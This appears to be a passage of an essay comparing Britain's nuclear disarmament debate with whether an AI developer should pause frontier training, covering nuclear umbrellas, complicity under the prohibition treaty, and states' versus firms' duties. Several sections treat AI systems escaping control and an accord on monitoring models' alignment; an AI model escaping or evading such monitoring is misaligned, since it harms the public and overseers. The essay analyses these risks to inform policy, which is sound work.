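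The third argument is about standing. According to The Strand Group's *Cabinets and the Bomb*, Quinlan listed prestige, a place among the leading powers and influence with the United States among Britain's motives, though he gave prestige little strategic weight. The Labour politician Aneurin Bevan had hoped that a nuclear-armed Britain could moderate the "two giants". One opponent of unilateral disarmament, writing in The Spectator (1981), was prepared to grant that the weapons had not yet brought this influence.

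### The case against it

In *British nuclear weapons*, McMahan (1981) concluded that Britain should give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally, strengthen its conventional forces and civil defence, and rely on the United States to deter nuclear blackmail. A Church of England working party reached a similar conclusion the following year.

In his 1982 review, McMahan argued that Zuckerman, who supported the British nuclear force, had unknowingly made the case for scrapping it. Zuckerman thought Britain's weapons made sense only as part of NATO's arsenal, and that NATO had far more than it needed. McMahan replied that NATO could then do without Britain's weapons and spend the money on conventional forces, which Zuckerman also wanted to strengthen.

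This doesn't quite follow, because NATO's surplus American warheads all depended on the same president's order, and removing some of them would not have removed a decision-maker. If a second centre of decision-making matters, it would be odd to start by cutting the British weapons. But Zuckerman also wrote that he did not believe "for one second" that Britain's own weapons were what deterred the Soviet Union. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI similarly says it has always been hard to define a NATO role for British weapons that American ones would not fill better.

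The cost is easier to measure. Britain spent £10.9 billion on nuclear programmes in 2024–25, or 18 per cent of its defence budget, and the share may rise towards a quarter, according to a parliamentary report described in UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*. IFS's *UK defence spending* (2025) estimates that the deterrent accounted for around half of defence equipment spending in 2023–24. Disarming would not save the whole nuclear budget, which also covers nuclear-powered attack submarines that carry no nuclear weapons. British Pugwash's *Aspects of UK Nuclear Weapons Possession* (2023) cites an estimate of at least £172 billion for replacing and running the nuclear force between 2019 and 2070, or about £3.4 billion a year.

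Quinlan's point about money already spent also applies to the four Dreadnought submarines that Britain is building to carry Trident. The first will enter service in the early 2030s, according to the UK government's *Major £8.4bn investment advances UK nuclear deterrent and backs British industry*. The programme has a budget of £31 billion plus a £10 billion contingency, and the Ministry of Defence had spent £17.4 billion of this by March 2024, according to Naval Technology's *UK commits further £6bn to Dreadnought*. Cancelling the programme would save only the unspent money, so the financial case for disarming is strongest just before a renewal and weakens as construction goes on.

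Britain is also buying twelve F-35A aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs. The foreword to Jinks's *Resolution Tempered With Restraint* links the purchase to the second-centre argument. But the bombs will be American, so Britain could hardly drop them if Washington refused. The aircraft give NATO another way to use nuclear weapons, but not another independent decision-maker.

Unilateralists also argued that nuclear weapons made Britain a target. Zuckerman answered that the Soviets would attack Britain anyway because it belonged to NATO. McMahan replied that an attack on a disarmed Britain would probably be smaller because there would be fewer targets. How much smaller would depend partly on whether the American bases remained. A reviewer in the London Review of Books (*How to make up your mind about the Bomb*) thought Britain might be safer without its own deterrent and "safer still" without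 the bases, though this would dismay other European countries.

Critics also said that Britain's weapons encouraged other countries to arm. McMahan pointed out that any case for a small British deterrent applies to most other states too. Quinlan doubted that British disarmament would change anyone's mind. He told MPs that India, Pakistan and France would follow their own interests, and that Iran would not be "in the least impressed" (evidence reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Foreign Affairs Committee Inquiry on Global Security*, 2008). But he thought that reductions by nuclear states strengthened the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because those states had promised to work towards disarmament. Britain's example might therefore have more effect on the many states that support the treaty than on the few that have or want the bomb.

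Zuckerman was inconsistent about whether Britain's example could influence the superpowers. He said that they would ignore British disarmament, but he also wanted Britain to keep its weapons to show them how small an adequate arsenal could be. McMahan noted that Britain had been setting this example of a small arsenal for more than twenty years without impressing them.

### Two conclusions from a small difference

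If the critics are right that the British force adds little to deterrence, a unilateralist can conclude that Britain would lose little by giving it up, and a supporter of the force can conclude that giving it up would achieve little. Both can be right, in which case the decision depends on side effects such as the money saved, the example set, the risk of accidents and the reaction of allies.

A contribution that is small compared with NATO's whole deterrent may still be large in absolute terms. If a nuclear war would kill 30 million people in Britain, and the British force lowers the yearly chance of such a war by 1 in 10,000, the force saves 3,000 lives a year on average. At £3.4 billion a year, it costs about £1.1 million per life saved. If it lowers the chance by only 1 in a million, the cost is about £113 million per life. Both reductions in risk are invented, and no evidence about the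 Cold War is precise enough to show which is nearer the truth.

Britain's nuclear force might also raise the chance of war, because a second centre of decision is another place where a false alarm or misunderstanding could lead to a launch. This risk comes from the same independence that is supposed to make the weapons useful. If their effect on deterrence is tiny, even a small risk of accident could outweigh it.

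Britain's contribution to deterrence may be small partly because France also has nuclear weapons. If each government disarmed because it thought the other's weapons made its own unnecessary, Western Europe would have no second centre of nuclear decision-making alongside the United States. So any argument that Britain's weapons are dispensable has to assume something about what France will do.

Quinlan thought that disarmament would become a practical question for Britain if either the defence budget came under such pressure that a major force had to be cut, or there was solid evidence that British withdrawal would "dependably secure" substantial action by others. He saw no sign of either in 2000. The second condition is hard to meet, because a government may be unable to find out how others would respond without disarming first. In *The future of United Kingdom nuclear weapons*, Quinlan (2006)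 complained that the government had published too little for anyone but "true believers" to reach firm conclusions. Twenty years later, MPs were still complaining that they could not scrutinise nuclear spending properly.

### What happens to the frontier if one developer stops

AI developers often overtake one another. Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and leading models have stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

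Given these figures, a developer can't easily claim that the frontier depends on it. If the current leader stopped, another company would probably release a better model within weeks or months. If every closed developer stopped and open-weight developers kept up their pace, open models would match the best closed ones in about four months.

But the seven-week figure measures how long a typical model leads. A company can overtake its own model, so the lead may pass between companies less often than the figure suggests. The figure also doesn't measure how far behind the next company is. The estimated gap for open models varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cyber capabilities, and *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. The newsletter Interconnects adds that such indexes run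 models in simple, standard setups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

A more basic problem is that all the figures come from a period when no developer dropped out. Rivals may have moved quickly because they could copy the leader or feared losing to it, and a pause would change both conditions.

We can work out how much this matters. Suppose the next developer is g months behind when the leader stops, and afterwards moves at a fraction f of its old pace. After T months, the frontier is later than it would have been by g + T(1 − f). For T = 24, this gives the following delays in months:

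| Gap to the next developer | Others keep their pace | Others slow by 10% | Others slow by 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 2 | 4.4 | 8 |
| 4 months | 4 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 12 months | 12 | 14.4 | 18 |

With a gap of two months, a 25 per cent slowdown among rivals adds three times as much delay as the leader's absence. Epoch's figures give some idea of the gap, g, but provide almost no information about f, the rivals' pace relative to what it would have been without the pause. Rivals might even speed up if they hired the paused developer's staff and won its customers. In that case, f would be above 1 and the pause could make frontier advances arrive earlier.

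### Leaders, followers and minor developers

In early September 2026, Anthropic led a separate index compiled by Artificial Analysis (2026), with OpenAI second and Meta third. The leading developer has the best chance of slowing others because they copy its models and try to beat them. The size of its lead also matters. OpenAI might have delayed the frontier by up to a year if it had stopped just after releasing GPT-4, but a developer only weeks ahead has much less to withhold.

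If a close follower stops, the current frontier doesn't change, but because the lead changes so often, the follower would probably have produced one of the next leading models. Without the follower, new leading models might appear less often. Each might also be a bigger improvement, because the remaining developers would keep improving their models between releases, so the average pace might hardly change. The follower's exit could still matter if it made the leader feel safe enough to spend longer on testing.

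A minor developer is most like Britain. If it stopped, frontier development would change little, and it would lose little influence. One exception is a minor developer that publishes the best open-weight model. If it stopped publishing, people who wanted to misuse such a model would have to use the next best one, so the harm it could prevent depends on how much better its own model would have been.

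A developer that barely affects how fast the frontier moves can still add to the danger. In the earlier example, five independent 10 per cent risks combined to give a 41 per cent chance that at least one system escapes. If one of the five developers leaves, the chance falls to 34 per cent, even if the frontier moves just as fast. The fall would be smaller if all five used similar methods that would fail in the same way, or if the remaining four took over the fifth's computers and became more reckless.

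Britain would save money by giving up its nuclear weapons, which is a reason to disarm. A commercial AI developer usually has a financial reason to continue, because it would lose customers by pausing, perhaps to the rivals it worries about.

### What a developer could still do after a pause

People who want a careful developer to keep building AI say that it matters for reasons besides its effect on the pace of AI progress. It may attract good researchers, set standards, influence governments and do safety research that others would neglect. Any of these benefits could outweigh the small delay from a pause, so the case for pausing depends partly on which of them the developer would keep.

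Cybersecurity offers some evidence that it matters who gets to a capability first. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 without releasing it, partners were already using the model to find and fix bugs. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that Mythos found most of them, but a developer that had released such a model to everyone at once would have given defenders less time. A developer that paused could not decide who got the next dangerous capability first, though it could keep lending out the models it already had.

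Safety research could continue fairly well at the start of a pause. Researchers could keep studying the company's existing models, then switch to open-weight ones when those fell behind. If the four-month figure is about right, their research would never be far from the frontier. But some dangers may appear first in the newest systems, and an outsider with a finished model cannot observe or change its training. The company would also need money for the research.

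Researchers are harder to keep, because those who joined to build the best models may leave for companies that still do, and would then speed up the developer's rivals. A paused developer could slow this by paying people to work on safety, but probably not for long without new products to sell. If many researchers would leave anyway, the developer should count their work for rivals as a drawback of the pause. But it shouldn't assume the worst, since some people would stay or join because it had paused.

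Stopping could strengthen or weaken norms. A company that stops gives up a lot, which is convincing evidence that it believes its own warnings. But rivals that want to stay in business can more easily copy a company that tests its models thoroughly and still makes money, and a paused developer could no longer show them that this was possible. Zuckerman's hopes for the British arsenal are a reason for caution here too, since rivals may ignore a good example even when it is easy to follow.

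A developer that paused would probably lose political influence more slowly than market share. Governments consult frontier developers partly for knowledge that outsiders lack, and they might find a company that had given up revenue more believable than one still selling models. Quinlan and Zuckerman both influenced the British debate for years after leaving their posts. But their experience stayed useful because nuclear strategy changed slowly. A paused developer's knowledge of the newest systems could be out of date within a year.

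## Renouncing the weapon while relying on an ally's

McMahan wanted Britain to scrap its nuclear weapons and rely on the United States to deter nuclear blackmail. A critic can ask how much Britain would have renounced if it still expected the United States to fire on its behalf.

A nuclear umbrella is a nuclear state's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) counts 33 states under one. Belarus relies on Russia, and the other 32 rely on the United States. Of the 33, 29 are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea.

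### Canada, Norway, Japan and New Zealand

Canada took part in the wartime atomic bomb project and decided afterwards not to build a bomb of its own. But from 1963 to 1984 Canadian forces had American nuclear warheads for some of their missiles and aircraft, and could use those warheads only with Washington's agreement.

Norway, a founding member of NATO, has refused since the late 1950s to let anyone station nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime. Because the policy covers only peacetime, Norway could still accept them in a war.

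In 1967 the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Satō, declared that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Japan still relied on American nuclear protection. In 2010 a government panel concluded that earlier governments had tacitly let American ships bring nuclear weapons into Japanese ports, despite the third pledge.

New Zealand went furthest. Its Labour government, elected in 1984, barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. The US Navy would not say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, so in February 1985 New Zealand turned away the destroyer USS Buchanan. The United States responded in 1986 by suspending its obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, the defence treaty linking the two countries with Australia. New Zealand wrote the ban into law in 1987 and has kept it. Losing the guarantee was less dangerous for New Zealand than it would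 have been for Norway, because New Zealand had no hostile neighbour and Australia was still an American ally.

### The Church and the Bomb

In 1982 a Church of England working party chaired by John Austin Baker published *The Church and the Bomb*. It argued that just war principles forbid the use of nuclear weapons, and that Britain should give up its own while staying in NATO. According to the peace-movement bibliography civilresistance.info, Britain would then have phased out its other forms of nuclear reliance, including, eventually, the American air and submarine bases.

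A defence minister answered that the plan would undermine deterrence and give the Soviet Union less reason to negotiate (Hansard, 1982). The General Synod, the Church's governing body, debated the report in February 1983. Archbishop Robert Runcie warned of a "traumatic effect" on NATO, and the Synod overwhelmingly rejected unilateral disarmament, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Church of England rejects unilateral A-disarmament* (1983). The report had angered Margaret Thatcher, but she called the debate "marvellous", according to the Church Times.

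According to the Church of England's *The Ethics of Nuclear Weapons* (2018), the Synod instead passed an amended motion stating that governments had a duty to maintain adequate forces against nuclear blackmail and aggression, but that even a small first use of nuclear weapons could never be justified. Hugh Montefiore, the Bishop of Birmingham, had proposed the amendment on first use. NATO's strategy at the time depended on being willing to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet conventional forces were winning. The Synod asked NATO to rely less on nuclear weapons but did not say what should replace them. So although the Synod had declined to make Britain a sheltered state, it was still protected by NATO's threat of first use, which it condemned.

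Soon after the vote, Baker (1983), in *Theology and Nuclear Weapons*, urged the Western alliance to cut its arsenal to a "minimum but sufficient deterrent" without waiting for the Soviets. He pointed out that if the small British and French forces could each hold back the Soviet Union, as their governments claimed, NATO could not need so many more weapons. This is a good argument against a huge arsenal, but it doesn't explain why Britain should be the one to disarm, since Britain's force was already small. Baker needed a further reason for leaving the remaining weapons in American hands.

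### Hypocrisy, free-riding and complicity

Whether a state that has renounced nuclear weapons is hypocritical to rely on an ally's depends on why it renounced them. A government that thinks, as Anscombe did, that killing the innocent is always wrong can't consistently ask an ally to threaten cities on its behalf. But a government that believes only that the fewer nuclear states there are, the better, can rely on an ally without hypocrisy, just as a householder can favour strict gun laws and still call the armed police.

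That belief is reasonable, because every new nuclear state is another government that could launch by mistake. There are nine nuclear-armed states now, and there would be 42 if every umbrella state built a bomb. If each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance a year of launching by mistake (an invented figure), the yearly chance of at least one mistaken launch would rise from 0.9 to 4.1 per cent.

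By relying on the American umbrella, allies may have kept down the number of nuclear states, but they may also have added to the number of American warheads. Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, writes in *Morality and Nuclear Weapons*, edited by Roberts (2023), that the superpowers built more than ten times as many weapons as deterrence probably required. One reason he gives is the need to deter a conventional attack in Europe.

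Critics accuse states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons of free-riding, because they enjoy protection while others bear the burden. These states reply that they provide troops, bases and intelligence, and that a warhead costs the same whether it protects one country or thirty. But the protector's main burden is the risk of a nuclear war over somebody else's territory. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked Kennedy whether he would sacrifice New York to save Paris. He got no reply, according to *France’s Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times. Allied troops and bases don't remove that risk, though they may make a war less likely.

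If an ally answers the free-riding charge by contributing more, it becomes more complicit in the nuclear threat, and complicity is the third charge. The ally asked for the threat, and its officers may help plan the strikes.

The usual reply is that an ally can press for restraint from inside the alliance. In November 1950 President Truman said that using the atomic bomb in Korea was under consideration. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington within days to argue against it, although Britain had no bomb yet. Truman told Attlee he hoped never to use the bomb but would not promise in writing to consult him. Truman was probably not close to using it, so the visit is better evidence that a non-nuclear ally can get a hearing than that it can prevent the bomb's use.

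States that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons don't always want restraint. Norwegian People's Aid reports that since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many of these umbrella states have increased their part in nuclear strike exercises and in conventional support for nuclear operations. New Zealand did want restraint, and it lost its US security guarantee when it insisted on a restriction that the US Navy would not accept. A state has some influence inside an alliance, but it may have to avoid making its most important demands in order to remain a member.

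### What the prohibition treaty forbids

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, makes complicity in nuclear armament illegal for the states that join it. They may not possess, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits (Article 1(1)(e)). By the end of 2025 the treaty had 74 parties, and another 25 states had signed but not ratified it.

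In *The prohibition to assist, encourage or induce prohibited activities*, the International Committee of the Red Cross interprets the clause to mean that a state assists a forbidden activity when its conduct contributes significantly to it. A state encourages or induces the activity when it makes the activity significantly more attractive to whoever carries it out. The help need not be essential, and the forbidden act need not happen, but remote or minimal contributions don't count. On this reading, a state can't excuse significant help by saying that its ally would have managed without it, which was roughly the excuse George's colleague offered him.

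States disagreed about how much a helper has to know or intend. During the negotiations, Sweden proposed inserting the word "intentionally", but other states rejected it. At the time, Austria suggested that knowledge was enough, but after the treaty was adopted it said the clause covers measures whose purpose is to actively support prohibited activities.

Austria also said that merely belonging to an alliance with nuclear states, or joining their military exercises, does not breach the clause, and the ICRC broadly agrees. The Philippines, for example, has a defence treaty with the United States and is a party to the prohibition treaty. But Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Nuclear Umbrella Arrangements and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* argues that a state that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons encourages that ally to possess them and threaten to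 use them. The legal study *Is the Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Accessible to Umbrella States?* also concludes that such a state can't join without breaching the treaty. Norwegian People's Aid finds that in 2025 all 33 umbrella states acted in ways the clause would forbid, though none broke the treaty, because none is a party to it.

The first stage of the Church of England plan would have failed this standard, because Britain would still have hosted American nuclear forces. The last stage might have met it if Britain had also stopped helping to plan NATO's nuclear strikes.

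### American doubts and French offers

The working party could assume the American guarantee would last while Britain gradually gave it up. European governments are now less sure of that guarantee. In 2025 President Macron opened a debate about whether French weapons could help protect the rest of Europe, and on 2 March 2026 he announced a policy of "forward deterrence" and the first increase in France's warheads since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*. Allies would join French nuclear exercises and temporarily host French aircraft, according to OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026).

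Ten countries have joined the French scheme so far, including Britain, Germany, Poland and Norway. Cyprus Mail's *Norway will come under France's nuclear umbrella* (2026) says that an attack on Norway could now trigger a French nuclear response. France alone decides when to fire, though, and has given no explicit guarantee, as the Hindustan Times report explains. French officials say their promise is more credible than America's because France shares a continent with the countries it would defend. But a presidential election next spring could change French policy. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) also argues that the scheme's success depends on NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continuing.

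Norway has tried to change as little as possible. Its prime minister said the country would still refuse nuclear weapons in peacetime and would not help pay for French ones, according to Free Press Journal's *Norway Joins French President Emmanuel Macron’s European Nuclear Deterrence Initiative*. These refusals limit Norway's complicity but make the charge of free-riding harder to answer.

Doubts about the umbrella weaken the case for relying on it, but they strengthen the argument that it limits the number of nuclear states. In 2025 and early 2026, people in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea talked more seriously about building their own bombs. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) says that one purpose of the French offer is to prevent this kind of spread. If the offer works, Europe will have more French warheads but no new nuclear states.

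### Buying the AI one declines to build

Suppose a European country bans training frontier models at home because it fears loss of control, while its hospitals, banks and army buy American models. It also counts on American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones.

The free-riding charge is weaker in the case of AI. An American president who promises to defend Norway accepts a danger for Norway's sake, but an American company that trains a frontier model puts Norway at risk whether or not Norwegians use the model.

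The complicity charge is stronger for AI, because Norway can rely on French warheads without paying for them, while a country that buys access to a model helps fund the next one. Under the ICRC's test, a country that provides 2 per cent of a developer's revenue might argue that its contribution is too small to count, but twenty such countries would together provide 40 per cent. A country can avoid most of this charge by using open-weight models, which it can run without paying their developer.

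A country may contribute more to frontier AI by supplying the industry than by buying from it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands banned frontier training at home but kept exporting these machines, it would leave its larger contribution in place.

The buyer also depends on its supplier's government. When the US government made Anthropic suspend its most capable models in June 2026, foreign customers lost access to them too.

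A developer can make a similar choice by ending its own frontier training and building its products on a rival's model. This leaves one fewer place where a system might escape. But the firm's fees help fund the rival's next model, and its products may bring in customers the rival would not otherwise have reached. The firm might press for restraint by refusing to adopt each new model until outside evaluators had tested it. The rival would take this seriously only if the firm was a large customer and could keep using an older model or switch to another supplier.

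### Would the abstainer want its protector to stop?

If a state that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons would want the ally to give them up too, its reliance is temporary, and it should be preparing to do without their protection. If it wouldn't, it thinks some state should have nuclear weapons and objects only to owning them itself. That can be a sensible division of labour, but it gives the ally no reason to disarm.

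New Zealand comes closest to wanting its protector to give up nuclear weapons, since it gave up the American security guarantee to keep its ban. The working party's plan was similar in that it ended with the removal of the American bases, though Baker himself would have let the alliance keep a small deterrent. Norway wants its protectors to keep their nuclear weapons as long as Russia has them. It can consistently support disarmament by everyone, but it can't present its own policy as an example of what the United States should do alone.

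A country that bans frontier training because it fears loss of control should want its ally to stop too, since an accident in the ally's laboratory would affect both countries. If it instead hopes the ally will stay ahead of China, it wants the training to continue elsewhere, and its ban, though it may still do some good, is mainly a choice about who does the training.

The question for the developer is whether it would support a law that stopped its supplier from training the next model. It can honestly say yes if it builds on a finished model and could manage without a successor. But if its plans for next year depend on a better model, it has a financial reason to say no, whatever its stated views on safety.

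### An accident in the ally's laboratory

An ally's lead in AI may protect a country from domination by a rival, much as a nuclear umbrella is meant to do. But it does not protect anyone from loss of control over AI, because threatening retaliation cannot prevent an accident.

If a country closes its own AI project, an accident can still happen in its ally's project or their rival's, and the alliance does not by itself make one less likely. If the ally has to test its systems less to stay ahead, keeping the lead that the country relies on makes an accident more likely.

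A nuclear umbrella can also endanger the people under it, by drawing them into a war or exposing them to nuclear winter. Those dangers mostly arise when deterrence fails. An ally's AI project could cause a catastrophe without any rival attacking, at the point when it succeeded in building the most capable system.

A country that fears loss of control therefore needs its ally to slow down or make its systems safer. Pressing for restraint from inside the alliance was only one of several arguments for relying on the nuclear umbrella, but here it becomes the main way an alliance could reduce the danger. The country's influence would come from what it could withhold, such as its purchases, its data centres or its chip-making machines.

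## Duties of states and duties of private firms

A country that gives up its nuclear weapons and has no ally to protect it risks millions of lives, including those of citizens who wanted to keep the weapons. Anscombe and Grisez thought that nobody may commit murder to avoid a risk, however large. But a prime minister who disarms risks everybody's life, while a private person who would rather die than kill mainly risks her own.

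### Holding citizens' safety in trust

The duty-based case against disarming alone treats a government as a trustee, someone who looks after what belongs to other people:

- A government holds its citizens' safety in trust.
- A trustee may not take grave risks with what she holds in order to keep her own conscience clear.
- Disarming alone, while a hostile rival stays armed, puts citizens' safety at grave risk.
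- A government may therefore not disarm alone, even if its leaders think the weapons are wrong.

A pacifist is free to turn down a job as a bodyguard, but if she takes it and stands aside when someone attacks her client, she has betrayed him. Similarly, a minister who can't bring himself to threaten retaliation can resign, but he can't stay in office and leave the country undefended.

In *Russia, China, and the Challenges of Asymmetry in Nuclear Ethics* (2024), Christopher Ford, a former US State Department official, calls deterring war a moral imperative and says that giving up the tools to deter nuclear-armed aggressors would be "rather immoral". He also worries that moral debate restrains only one side. Campaigners have much less influence over Moscow and Beijing than over democracies, and Russian and Chinese leaders may take Western scruples as a sign that threats will work. Ford thinks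 Vladimir Putin hoped those scruples would make his nuclear threats over Ukraine effective, but admits that it is very hard to know what Russian and Chinese leaders really think about nuclear ethics.

The second premise is about leaders who act on their own consciences. If voters had elected Labour in 1983 on its promise of a non-nuclear defence policy, its ministers would have been carrying out the voters' decision. But children and people who voted against Labour would have borne the risk too, so an election weakens the objection but does not remove it.

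### Walzer's supreme emergency

Under the trustee argument, a government must protect its citizens, but the argument doesn't settle what it may do to other people in the process. Walzer addresses that question in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) with an exception for extreme danger, which he calls a supreme emergency. The danger must be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. He thought Britain met both conditions when it first bombed German cities, but not after about 1942, when Germany was no longer likely to win.

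Walzer argued that nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency permanent. He thought deterrence was a bad way of coping but possibly the only practical one, so governments could threaten what it would be wrong to do while they looked for alternatives. This greatly stretches his first condition, that the danger be imminent. An emergency that lasts for decades is no longer imminent in the sense that excused Britain in 1940, and a government in a permanent emergency has little reason to look for a way out.

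Any government can also claim to be in an emergency. Ford quotes Ivan Ilyin, a Russian fascist writer whom Putin admires and who praised the warrior who knowingly takes on the guilt of killing to defeat evil. Ford contrasts this with the self-questioning of Western ethics, but Ilyin's warrior is uncomfortably close to Walzer's leader, who does wrong to save his people and remains guilty of it. The main difference is that Walzer sets limits, which a permanent emergency erodes.

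Walzer also saw that his exception treats states differently from individuals. A person may not kill an innocent bystander to save his own life, yet a community in an emergency seems to be allowed more. Walzer wasn't sure he could explain the difference, but suggested it might just be the number of people at stake.

### Foreigners' rights and citizens' own lives

A government's duty to its citizens is limited by the rights of foreigners, just as a father who must do a great deal to save his sick daughter may not take a kidney from somebody else's child. Doyle (2015), in *Moral and Political Necessities for Nuclear Disarmament*, describes the philosopher Steven Lee's view that deterrence is wrong mainly because it holds civilians hostage without their consent, even if they never find out. Defenders of deterrence can answer that a successful threat leaves the hostages unharmed. That is a good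 reason to prefer deterrence to war, but it doesn't show that the hostages had a duty to give up their safety for anyone else.

The trustee argument also has a problem on its own terms, because deterrence gambles with citizens' lives too. If a trustee has put her client's savings in a risky company, she can defend keeping the shares only by comparing that risk with the risk of selling them. McMahan thought that Americans themselves would be better off if their country disarmed, so he could accept the first two premises and reject the third.

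Doyle considers whether a leader may responsibly make his country vulnerable in the hope that a rival will reciprocate. He finds that consequentialists will disagree depending on how risk-averse they are, and that Kantians may require the step but still want the leader to take it prudently. He concludes that a path to disarmament is morally responsible only if no step on it violates anyone's morally important interests or rights. By that standard, keeping the weapons isn't responsible either, since it violates the rights of the people they hold hostage every day.

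The trustee argument shows that leaders can't justify disarming by their own scruples alone and that they owe their citizens an explanation of how they will protect them afterwards, but it doesn't prove that a state must stay armed.

### What an AI firm lacks

AI companies sometimes speak as if they had a state's duty to protect the nation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It also quotes Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress that pausing American AI development would hand power to adversaries. Whether a firm can have such a duty depends on where the state's duty comes from.

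States and private firms have different duties partly because they have different authority. A government taxes its citizens, can conscript them and forbids them to raise private armies. Because it takes away most of their means of defending themselves, it owes them a defence. An AI firm has authority over only its staff and its property. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to give up profit for the public good but gives them no authority over the public.

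Citizens have also consented to their government, at least in the thin sense that they can vote it out. An AI firm's investors have agreed to risk their money, and its customers have accepted its terms of service. Neither group can agree to a risk of catastrophe on behalf of everyone else, who have no vote on the firm's board.

Dependence is a better basis for a firm's duties. A hospital or a bank may come to rely on a firm's model, and the firm would wrong them by switching it off overnight. But the firm can meet this duty by keeping the model running, without training a more powerful one.

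A state's duty to protect its citizens is especially strong because they usually have no other protector. An American AI firm is never in that position, because the people it says it is protecting already have a government with an army and intelligence services.

A mandate matters when a firm imposes a grave risk on the public and justifies it by national security, because the firm is then claiming a state's permission without a state's authority or accountability. Companies do not need a mandate for everything they do. Airlines and drug makers, for example, endanger people within limits that regulators set, and they justify the danger by the service they provide.

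### Three ways to borrow the state's duty

A firm could act as the state's contractor. During the Second World War, the US government hired the chemical company DuPont to build the reactors that made plutonium for the atomic bomb. DuPont could point out that the government had decided the country needed the bomb and was answerable for that decision. An AI firm with a defence contract can make a similar claim, but only about the work the contract covers. A contract to analyse satellite images doesn't authorise the firm to train the most powerful model it can and sell it around the world.

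A contractor can also refuse a government's demands. Anthropic refused to remove safety restrictions for the Department of Defense, and Trump then ordered the government to phase out its products, according to TheWrap's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*. Anthropic lost a customer, but the government evidently thought it could manage without the company.

A firm could instead appoint itself as a guardian. A rescuer doesn't need permission to break a window and pull a child out of a burning house, but he needs more than good intentions if he puts the whole street in danger, and more still if he profits from the rescue. If Walzer's exception depends only on the number of lives at stake, a firm that expects to save millions could claim it just as a state could. So could any firm with a frightening enough forecast, including the careless rival that the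 guardian fears. It seems better to reserve the exception for institutions that the people at risk can remove from power.

The third way is more convincing. A doctor on an aeroplane has a duty to treat a sick passenger because nobody else on board can. If only one firm has a model that can find the flaws in a country's power grid, that firm should help find them, even without a contract. But the doctor's duty is to use the skill she has, and she would need a separate justification for acquiring new skills by experimenting on the passengers.

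A firm might argue that only its next model will be able to defend against a rival's. That may be true, in which case the government has a reason to commission the model and set the conditions for building it. But it doesn't give the firm the right to decide by itself how much risk the public should bear.

### When the president opposes slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* notes that Amodei was not asking them to stop training. He also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced AI technology. Two days later, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he called the companies' concerns a hoax and said that whoever wins AI wins.

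An elected president has a better claim than a chief executive to judge what national security requires. But a firm can slow down without overruling Trump, even if he says that doing so would help China, because he was rejecting new rules and did not order anyone to keep up the pace. His former AI adviser David Sacks told the companies that he supported a decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

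Sacks was mocking the companies, but he was right about permission. Amodei had said that voluntary action by a single company would not be enough. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks one firm's pause would make the world safe, but it doesn't answer Lackey's complaint about endangering strangers, which applies whatever rivals do. Sacks also suspected that the companies wanted to avoid being sued for damage their products might cause. If so, the threat of lawsuits was giving them a reason to be careful, as intended.

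The case would be different if Congress passed a law requiring a firm to continue. The firm would then have to obey or refuse openly and accept the penalty, and its staff could resign. A president's social media posts don't create that kind of obligation. His view also isn't necessarily the state's settled view, since voters elected Democratic majorities to Congress in November, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

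### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. Each company undertook to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- have an internal team check that the controls work
- have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them as well
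- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this and making sure that any problems are fixed

The accord is voluntary. It sets up no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of the year, and to aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

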